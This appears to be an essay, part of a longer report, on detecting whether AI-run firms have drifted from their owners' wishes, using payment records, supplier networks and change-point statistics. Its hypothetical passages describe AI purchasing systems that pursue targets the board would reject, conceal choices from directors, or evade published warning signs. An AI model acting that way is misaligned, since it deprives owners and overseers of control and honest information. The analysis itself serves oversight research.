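The simplest evidence is a company's own statement. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, says that an AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, its shop in San Francisco. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as placing orders, as well as answer questions.) According to Fortune (2026), Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson says the arrangement has zero human "decision-makers". *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, is more cautious. It says that most daily decisions happen without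 human input and that Luna asks "the Board" when it gets stuck.

Luna's first dismissal of an employee shows how much such statements can leave out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon's staff prompted Luna to look for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs also signed the shop's lease and formally employs its workers, so a map drawn from contracts would show a human-run company.

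Software identifiers could in principle replace such statements. ERC-8004 is a public blockchain registry where owners can list their agents. But registration is voluntary, and most agent owners have not declared themselves, according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis by the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs. Registration also would not show that an AI runs the company, since a human-run company could register an agent that only orders its paper.

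Several new payment systems let software buy things, and each leaves different evidence:

| System | What it does | What an outsider still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | Lets a seller verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase | Whether the user chose the seller or only set a budget |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe | Lets a user buy from a merchant inside a conversation with an AI assistant | Who runs the merchant |
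| x402 | Lets a program pay for a web service as part of its request | Whether the program is an AI agent, and who controls it |

The first two are designed around a user's consent, so a purchase through either is poor evidence that no person made the decision. Unlike x402, neither makes its full volume public.

In an x402 payment, a program requests something, such as data, from a server. The server replies with a price and the web status code 402, "Payment Required". The program sends the request again with a signed payment authorization. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the authorization, posts the payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee. Nearly all the payments are in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar.

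Anyone can see a payment's two wallets, amount and time. In this, the record is far better than a bank transfer's, and much better than the one Critch feared digital money would leave. But it doesn't show who owns the wallets, and, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out, it looks like any other authorized USDC transfer. The same payment could come from an AI that chose the seller, an AI carrying out a person's order, or a simple script with no AI.

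Response times have a similar weakness. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for consumers and other agents sold for businesses. The buyers favored the first offer they received so strongly that speed gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times larger than quality did. If real purchasing agents behave this way, human-run suppliers will have good reason to automate their quotes too. A reply within a second would then show that a supplier had automated its quotes, but not who set its prices. Conversely, an AI-run plant might take a day to answer if its owner approved every contract.

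### How much do agents pay, and how much is artificial?

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of x402. It examines 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, a blockchain built by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. For the busiest receiving addresses, it traces where the paying wallets got their money and where the money went next.

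The researchers called a payment fictitious if a wallet paid itself or if the payment belonged to a cluster of wallets that no money ever left. By that test, 21.2 percent of payments were fictitious, and they accounted for 54 percent of the value. Another 63.8 percent passed between wallets in the same cluster, which were typically linked because one source had funded them. The remaining 15 percent went to recipients outside any cluster the researchers had identified.

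In one cluster, a single funder supplied 337 wallets with identical sums of $40 or $50. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which belonged to a service called lnpay, and about 98 percent of the money went back to the funder. The cluster's inside share was therefore close to 100 percent, as it would be in Critch's web, but the most likely reason here is that one operator was moving its own money in a circle.

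Ling and colleagues do not claim that every cluster has a single owner, because a company that holds wallets for thousands of customers would also fund them from one account. Their estimate of the value that independent parties exchanged therefore ranges from $0.19 million, the amount shown to have reached a listed service, to $20.3 million, the amount they could not prove to be fictitious.

Inflating the payment count is cheap because the facilitators pay all the network fees, which came to about $356,000 for 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each. Companies then cite the count as evidence that agents are buying things.

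Hodge started with $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. He removed wallets that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then looked for payers that behaved like agents, using two tests. The looser test required small payments of varying amounts. The stricter test also required the pattern to last for months and the payer either to appear in an agent registry or to buy from more than one seller. About $1.9 million (7.5 percent of the $25.6 million) passed the looser test, and about $0.15 million (0.6 percent) passed the stricter one. Hodge acknowledges that these figures may be too low, because an agent that does one job may buy the same service at the same price every time.

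*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, gives a much larger figure of $2.59 billion on five blockchains in August 2026 alone. But 88 percent of this passed through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. Bitquery counted every authorized transfer of the same form as an x402 payment, whether or not a known x402 facilitator had posted it. Ling and colleagues found that counting this way on Base would have raised their total from $44.1 million to $772 million.

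| Study | Period | Payments (million) | Total value | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Sept 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 | $44.1 million | $0.19–20.3 million possibly independent |
| Hodge | May 2025 to Sept 2026 | 198.9 | $52.7 million | $0.15–1.9 million apparently from agents |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | 18.3 | $2.59 billion | $317 million without the one contract |

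The analysis firm Artemis filters out wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to inflate volume. According to the crypto research firm Four Pillars, the filter flagged an average of 64 percent of x402 payments between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90 percent on the worst day. Artemis keeps the filter's rules secret to prevent evasion, so nobody else can check them. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, published by a16z crypto, an investor in the industry, gives a reported volume of $24 million over 30 days, of which $3 million appeared on blockchains and $1.6 million remained after Artemis's filter.

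The studies differ on which payments come from agents, but they all find that the amounts are small. Hodge's unscreened total of $52.7 million over 16 months is less than the pump maker's second-largest distributor pays it in one year. Software uses x402 mainly for tiny purchases of data and computing, so an outsider would not expect to find an order for motors there. An AI-run firm can also avoid x402. Luna has a company credit card, and etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that an employee said much of the shop's stock comes from Amazon.

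### Experiments with AI shopkeepers and traders

Andon Labs had worked with Anthropic on an earlier shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which an agent named Claudius ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while another agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. Claudius could not make payments, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. By a strict definition, Claudius may not have been running the business, although its customers dealt with an AI.

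The business largely stopped having loss-making weeks, but the AI chief executive was a weak check. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months ahead, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Two AI-run companies using the same model could have the same problem, and a counterparty map would show them as independent firms.

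In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking their owners for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. On average, the employees rated the deals as fair. This gives some support to Christiano's view that automated trade can serve the people the agents represent, though the stakes were low and the traders were colleagues.

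Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on a median price of $12. But employees rated deals by the two models as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint. Owners may fail to notice when an agent gets them a worse deal, and an outsider who sees only that a trade took place would be even less likely to notice.

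Even without drift, agents may choose partners differently from people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared AI agents in a simulated market, where sellers knew more than buyers, with people in an earlier experiment. A larger share of the agents traded, but they concentrated their trade on far fewer sellers. This tendency could lead the pump maker's purchasing system to move most of its orders to three suppliers even while following its instructions.

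Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, comes closer to being an AI-run firm. Its AI, Luna, had a budget of $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. After about five months, just over $60,000 was left and the shop had taken in around $20,000, according to etailment. Running the AI had also cost about $20,000. Rent of $7,500 a month would add $37,500 over that period, leaving almost nothing for stock and wages, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills from outside Luna's budget. An outsider with only the shop's own accounts would miss any such payments.

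The shop's known suppliers and service providers include Amazon, Anthropic, local artists, a landlord and the security company ADT. None is known to be AI-run, so the share of the shop's purchases from AI-run entities is probably close to zero.

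## Which network changes would distinguish drift from ordinary business change?

Buying from AI-run suppliers is a weak sign of drift because AI-run firms that serve their owners well would do the same. Likewise, any other change in a firm's counterparties is a useful sign only if it is more common in drifting firms than in firms that are growing, cutting costs, avoiding a tariff, absorbing a merger, being defrauded by their managers or automating their purchasing.

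Fraud is a special case of drift, because managers who deceive shareholders have departed from what the shareholders want. An investigator still needs to know whether a manager or an AI system is responsible, since dismissing a manager does not correct an AI purchasing system.

### What one sign is worth

Nobody knows how many AI-run firms have drifted, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose one AI-run firm in 1,000 has drifted, and a sign appears in 80 percent of drifting firms and 5 percent of the others. Among 100,000 AI-run firms, 100 have drifted, and 80 of those show the sign. Of the 99,900 that have not drifted, 4,995 also show it. An outsider who flags every firm with the sign would flag 5,075 firms, of which only 80, or about 1.6 percent, have drifted.

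The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

If one firm in 1,000 has drifted, and a sign appears in 80 percent of drifting firms and 5 percent of ordinary ones, seeing the sign multiplies the odds of drift by 16, from 1:999 to 16:999. That is a probability of about 1.6 percent. The probability would be 14 percent if one firm in 100 had drifted, and 0.16 percent if one in 10,000 had. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a flagged firm would be more likely than not to have drifted only if the sign appeared in no more than about one in 1,000 ordinary firms, even if every drifting firm had it.

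In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst compared seven models that predict accounting fraud. Even the best flagged more than 100 honest companies for each fraudulent one, compared with about 62 for the invented sign. They judged all seven too costly for auditors, but two offered investors a net benefit, presumably because an investor can sell the shares while an auditor has to investigate.

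Some of those "honest" companies may be frauds that nobody has caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), the source of the earlier estimate that only a third of frauds come to light, also estimates that 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If the models flag hidden frauds as readily as known ones, each known fraud on the list comes with two hidden ones, and a ratio of 100 false alarms to one known fraud becomes 98 to three, or about 33 to one. That is still far too many false alarms to justify accusing a company.

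### Why several signs may add little

If a firm shows three independent signs of this strength, their likelihood ratios multiply to 16³, or 4,096. The odds of drift become about four to one, a probability of about 80 percent. Two such signs would give a probability of about 20 percent.

In practice, signs such as those left by a new middleman tend to occur together, because one event can cause several of them. Suppose that 2 percent of ordinary firms go through a merger or a tariff shock in a given year, that those firms show each sign 80 percent of the time, just as drifting firms do, and that each sign still appears in 5 percent of ordinary firms overall. All three signs then appear together in about 1 percent of ordinary firms, roughly 80 times as often as if they were independent, and a firm with all three has less than a 5 percent chance of having drifted.

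If the outsider can confirm that the firm had no merger or tariff shock, the probability rises to about 92 percent. Checking for an ordinary cause can therefore be more useful than finding another sign. In practice the outsider cannot rule out every ordinary cause, so 92 percent is optimistic.

Corruption investigators have met a similar problem. In *‘Red Flags of Corruption’ in World Bank Projects*, Kenny and Musatova looked for 13 commonly accepted warning signs in a small sample of water and sanitation projects. Almost every contract had at least one, and contracts linked to corruption allegations did not have notably more than the others. Studying only known offenders would not have revealed this, because it would not show how often the same signs appear in honest projects.

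### Six candidate signs

| Sign | How drift could cause it | Best innocent explanation | Record that could separate the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess turnover | A purchasing system pursues a target the board would reject | A redesigned product, a merger or a tariff | Competitors' turnover; device approvals; merger announcements |
| New intermediaries without a function | A trader hides a plant the board has ruled out | Credit, licensing or tariff planning | The original seller's shipments to other customers |
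| Newly formed partners | The system accepts companies that nobody has vetted | New exporters and subsidiaries are common | Company registers and later accounts |
| Growing trade among AI-run entities | The system avoids partners that ask for human approval | AI-run suppliers are cheaper, or there are more of them | Prices from human-run rivals |
| Loss of ties to final human customers | Sales targets reward buyers who need no satisfied users | A switch from direct sales to distributors | The distributors' own customers |
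| New secrecy about partners | The system conceals choices that would alarm the board | Competition or a customer's request | Whether similar firms also became secretive; partners' own filings |

Excess turnover is hard to recognize, because a firm with 200 suppliers could easily lose between 18 and 102 of them in a year if one event can remove several. Automation can also raise turnover without any drift. If the pump maker's new purchasing system reviews all 200 suppliers in its first year, a burst of changes is natural. Turnover that stayed high in the third year would be harder to explain, especially if the firm was losing suppliers it had used for a decade.

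An intermediary is more suspicious if the original seller still ships directly to all its other customers. Knowing who owns the intermediary may then help to separate fraud from drift. If it belongs to the purchasing manager's brother, the most likely explanation is a kickback. If nobody connected to the pump maker profits from it, an error or a badly designed purchasing target becomes more likely. However, an outsider can show only that a company has none of the usual functions, not that it has no function at all.

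Newly formed partners are worth checking again after a year. By then an ordinary start-up will have filed accounts, hired people and found other customers, or else closed. A company whose only business is still selling to the pump maker is more unusual, though there may be many like it after a tariff rise.

Trade among AI-run entities is stronger evidence of drift if the buyer pays extra for it. If the pump maker buys from an AI-run plant that charges 15 percent more than a human-run rival for the same motor, a lower price can't explain the choice, though faster delivery or better quality might. Without price data, the likelihood ratio could be close to 1, as in the earlier example.

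Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's power over a firm depends partly on the firm's need for them, so it matters who its final customers are. The pump maker sells $150 million of pumps directly to hospitals. If that fell to $50 million while its sales to distributors rose by $100 million, patients would still be at the end of the chain. If the $100 million came instead from operators of automated data centers buying small pumps to cool their servers, the company would need hospitals less. The board could still have chosen this as a strategy, and the company might disclose that in its annual report.

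Secrecy alone is the weakest of the six signs, because ordinary firms often hide their partners' names. An outsider can also see only that the pump maker is withholding names from the public. Drift would involve the firm doing things its directors did not know about or did not want, and a company can keep its partners out of public records while telling its board everything.

None of these signs shows what the directors want. Another useful sign would be trade with a partner that the company has publicly promised to avoid. If the pump maker's supplier code requires inspected plants and a bill of lading names an uninspected one, someone may have made a mistake. If a newspaper reports the purchase and the shipments are still arriving six months later, the directors either accept them or cannot stop them. An outsider could ask the company which is true.

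### How well do methods for detecting change work?

Statisticians have methods for detecting changes in a series of network maps, but they have tested these mostly on emails, physical contacts and votes rather than on firms. In *Modeling and Detecting Change in Temporal Networks*, Wilson, Stevens and Woodall (2016) adapt the control chart, a tool from factory inspection. In a baseline phase, the analyst calculates a statistic for each map and finds its average μ and standard deviation σ. After that, any value outside μ ± 3σ raises an alarm.

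The pump maker normally gains 60 suppliers a year, or five a month. If the standard deviation is two, the chart raises an alarm above 11. If the rate rises permanently to eight, a month above 11 will come only about once in 15 months. For small, lasting changes, Wilson and colleagues recommend charting a weighted average of past and present values:

Zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is this month's number of new suppliers, Zₜ₋₁ is last month's average and λ is often 0.2. Averaging smooths out chance variation, so the limits narrow to μ ± σ. The alarm level falls from 11 to 7, and the average would typically cross it about five months after the change.

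In simulations where nothing had changed, each of four charts gave a false alarm once every 317 to 447 maps on average. If the charts were independent, at least one would give a false alarm about every 94 maps. With monthly maps, that is about one false alarm every eight years for one firm, but nearly 130 a year across 1,000 firms.

Some changes also take a long time to detect. One chart detected a merger of two groups within about two maps. When one group split in two, the fastest chart took about 33 maps, even with a baseline of 1,000 maps (83 years of monthly data). With a baseline of 50 maps, the fastest took about 145 maps or more, which is at least 12 years. A set of AI-run firms gradually closing itself off from the rest of the economy would be a split of this kind.

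*Detecting change points in the large-scale structure of evolving networks* (Peel and Clauset, 2014) fits two models to the latest few maps, one with a change and one without. It simulates 1,000 series with no change and sets the alarm level so that only 5 percent of them exceed it. The false-alarm rate in the paper's tests was close to 5 percent, but that rate applies to a single test. An outsider who tested a firm every month at that level would have about a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the tests were independent.

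Successive tests are not independent, because they use many of the same maps. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026), which concerns the monitoring of patients' behavior, explains that the usual corrections for repeated testing therefore do not directly apply. It simulates the monitoring and sets the alarm level from the results.

A baseline that moves forward with time creates the opposite risk. Wilson and colleagues recommend one for networks that are expected to evolve, since a growing firm would otherwise keep raising alarms. But *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that once the baseline and the recent data both come from after the change, there is no difference to detect. If the pump maker switched to uninspected plants two years ago, a comparison with last year would not detect the switch. An outsider should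 also compare the current network with the network from a fixed period before the AI system took over purchasing.

### Did the pattern change, or only the amount of business?

*A Two-Count Baseline for Change Detection on Dynamic Networks* (Ali, 2026) compares 13 published methods with a score that uses only the number of active points and the number of links. The tests used ten networks with known events, such as Christmas in a student dormitory. The simple score ranked an event above a quiet period about 75 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the best published method. That difference was not statistically significant, but none of the 13 methods did significantly better than the simple score.

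This seems to be because many events change the amount of activity. Large changes in activity occurred in 45 percent of the events and 15 percent of the quiet periods, a likelihood ratio of 3. An alarm at the pump maker might mean only that it was making more pumps and buying more parts.

Peel and Clauset found that simple measures missed most changes, but their simulations kept the expected number of links constant, so the average number of links would not reveal the changes. Simple measures also did badly on their two real networks, and Ali did not test Peel and Clauset's method, so the disagreement is not fully resolved.

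Ali also rearranged networks while keeping every point's number of links the same. Several methods that follow each point over time responded to the change, but most that ignore which point is which barely did. Similarly, if the pump maker replaces an inspected motor plant with an uninspected one, its number of suppliers stays the same, and only a method that tracks names can detect the switch. Such a method depends heavily on correct name matching.

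### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test would compare drifting AI-run firms with **matched peers**, meaning firms of similar size in the same industry that buy from the same countries. If the pump maker loses 75 suppliers in a year, up from 60, while its peers' average rises from 58 to 72, its losses have grown by 15 and theirs by 14, an excess of one supplier. The comparison removes the effect of a tariff that hits every firm, but not of a merger that involves only the pump maker. Some peers should be AI-run firms that have not drifted, because otherwise the test might detect only automation.

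Each firm also needs a baseline of several years, so that each January is compared with earlier Januaries. The researchers should define the signs, the alarm levels and the length of the test before they see any results. Ali's study shows how easily a bad measure can otherwise look good. In one of his networks, events came six months apart, and a score that never changed got perfect marks under a common scoring rule because the rule made its alarms recur at even intervals too.

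With 1,000 firms and six signs, the researchers would make 6,000 comparisons. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they would flag about 300 by chance. Holm's correction, which Ali uses, ranks the results by p-value, smallest first. The first p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 6,000, the next below 0.05 ÷ 5,999, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false flag at 5 percent or less, but it would miss many real changes.

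*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) also considers a looser goal for monitoring many series at once, which is to limit the expected share of flags that are false. That would suit an investigator who can examine 50 firms and accept that some are innocent. Neither correction deals with ordinary causes, so a firm that really did change its partners because of a merger would still be flagged under both.

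Someone who has not seen the maps has to decide which firms have drifted. An independent panel could ask directors about specific decisions, such as the choice of motor plant, and compare their answers with what the firm did. Suppose the panel found 30 drifting firms and chose 300 peers, and a sign appeared in 24 of the drifting firms and 15 of the peers. The estimated likelihood ratio would be 16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 27. That would be precise enough to be useful, but the base rate would have to come from a separate random sample of firms.

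### No confirmed cases to learn from

Nobody can run this test yet, because there is no confirmed case of an AI-run firm that has drifted. Researchers could still estimate the denominator of each likelihood ratio by counting how often a sign appears in ordinary firms. A sign found in 5 percent of them has a ratio of at most 20, even if every drifting firm shows it. Researchers could therefore discard weak signs now, but they would need known cases of drift to confirm good ones.

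Fraud can serve as a substitute for drift because many cases are known and it can leave traces in a firm's network. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021), which searched a map of Bulgarian firms' transactions from 2016 and 2017, describes this kind of fraud as "inevitably" a community activity. But a firm can drift without any partner's help and may have nothing to hide.

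Changes of ownership have known dates, so when a new owner takes over the pump maker, researchers could measure how long its network takes to show the change. But a takeover is usually sudden, and the new owner is entitled to choose new suppliers. The measurement would show how fast a map reflects a new direction, but not whether that direction was unwanted.

Researchers could also stage drift in a simulated market. They could secretly change the targets of an AI purchasing system, then ask analysts who see only the trading records to identify the affected firm. Because the researchers would know the right answer, they could measure the analysts' false-alarm rate, though only for the kinds of drift they had thought of.

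### Firms that look normal

A drifting firm could use a published list of signs to avoid detection by changing suppliers slowly, choosing intermediaries with long histories and continuing to name its customers. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary firms show a sign. If drifting firms learned to show it only 10 percent of the time instead of 80, its likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to 2.

Something similar may have happened in public procurement. GIACE, an anti-corruption research program, reports that the share of contracts with a single bidder fell from 22 to 18 percent after the World Bank changed its rules in 2003. Its researchers were wary of calling this a success, because corrupt officials and companies might have found subtler methods. Keeping the signs secret would make them harder to evade, but then nobody else could check them. Records that the firm does not write, such as a supplier's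 customs declarations, would be better to rely on, because the firm would need the supplier's help to falsify them.

Drift that leaves partners unchanged, such as testing each pump less, is a harder limit because no choice of network signs can reveal it. Suppose that half of all drifting firms drift this way and show the sign no more often than ordinary firms do, while 80 percent of the other half show it. The sign then appears in 42.5 percent of drifting firms, and a flagged firm has only a 0.8 percent chance of having drifted. Not finding the sign would lower the chance of drift from 0.1 percent to only about 0.06 percent, instead of the 0.02 percent that the original figures imply.
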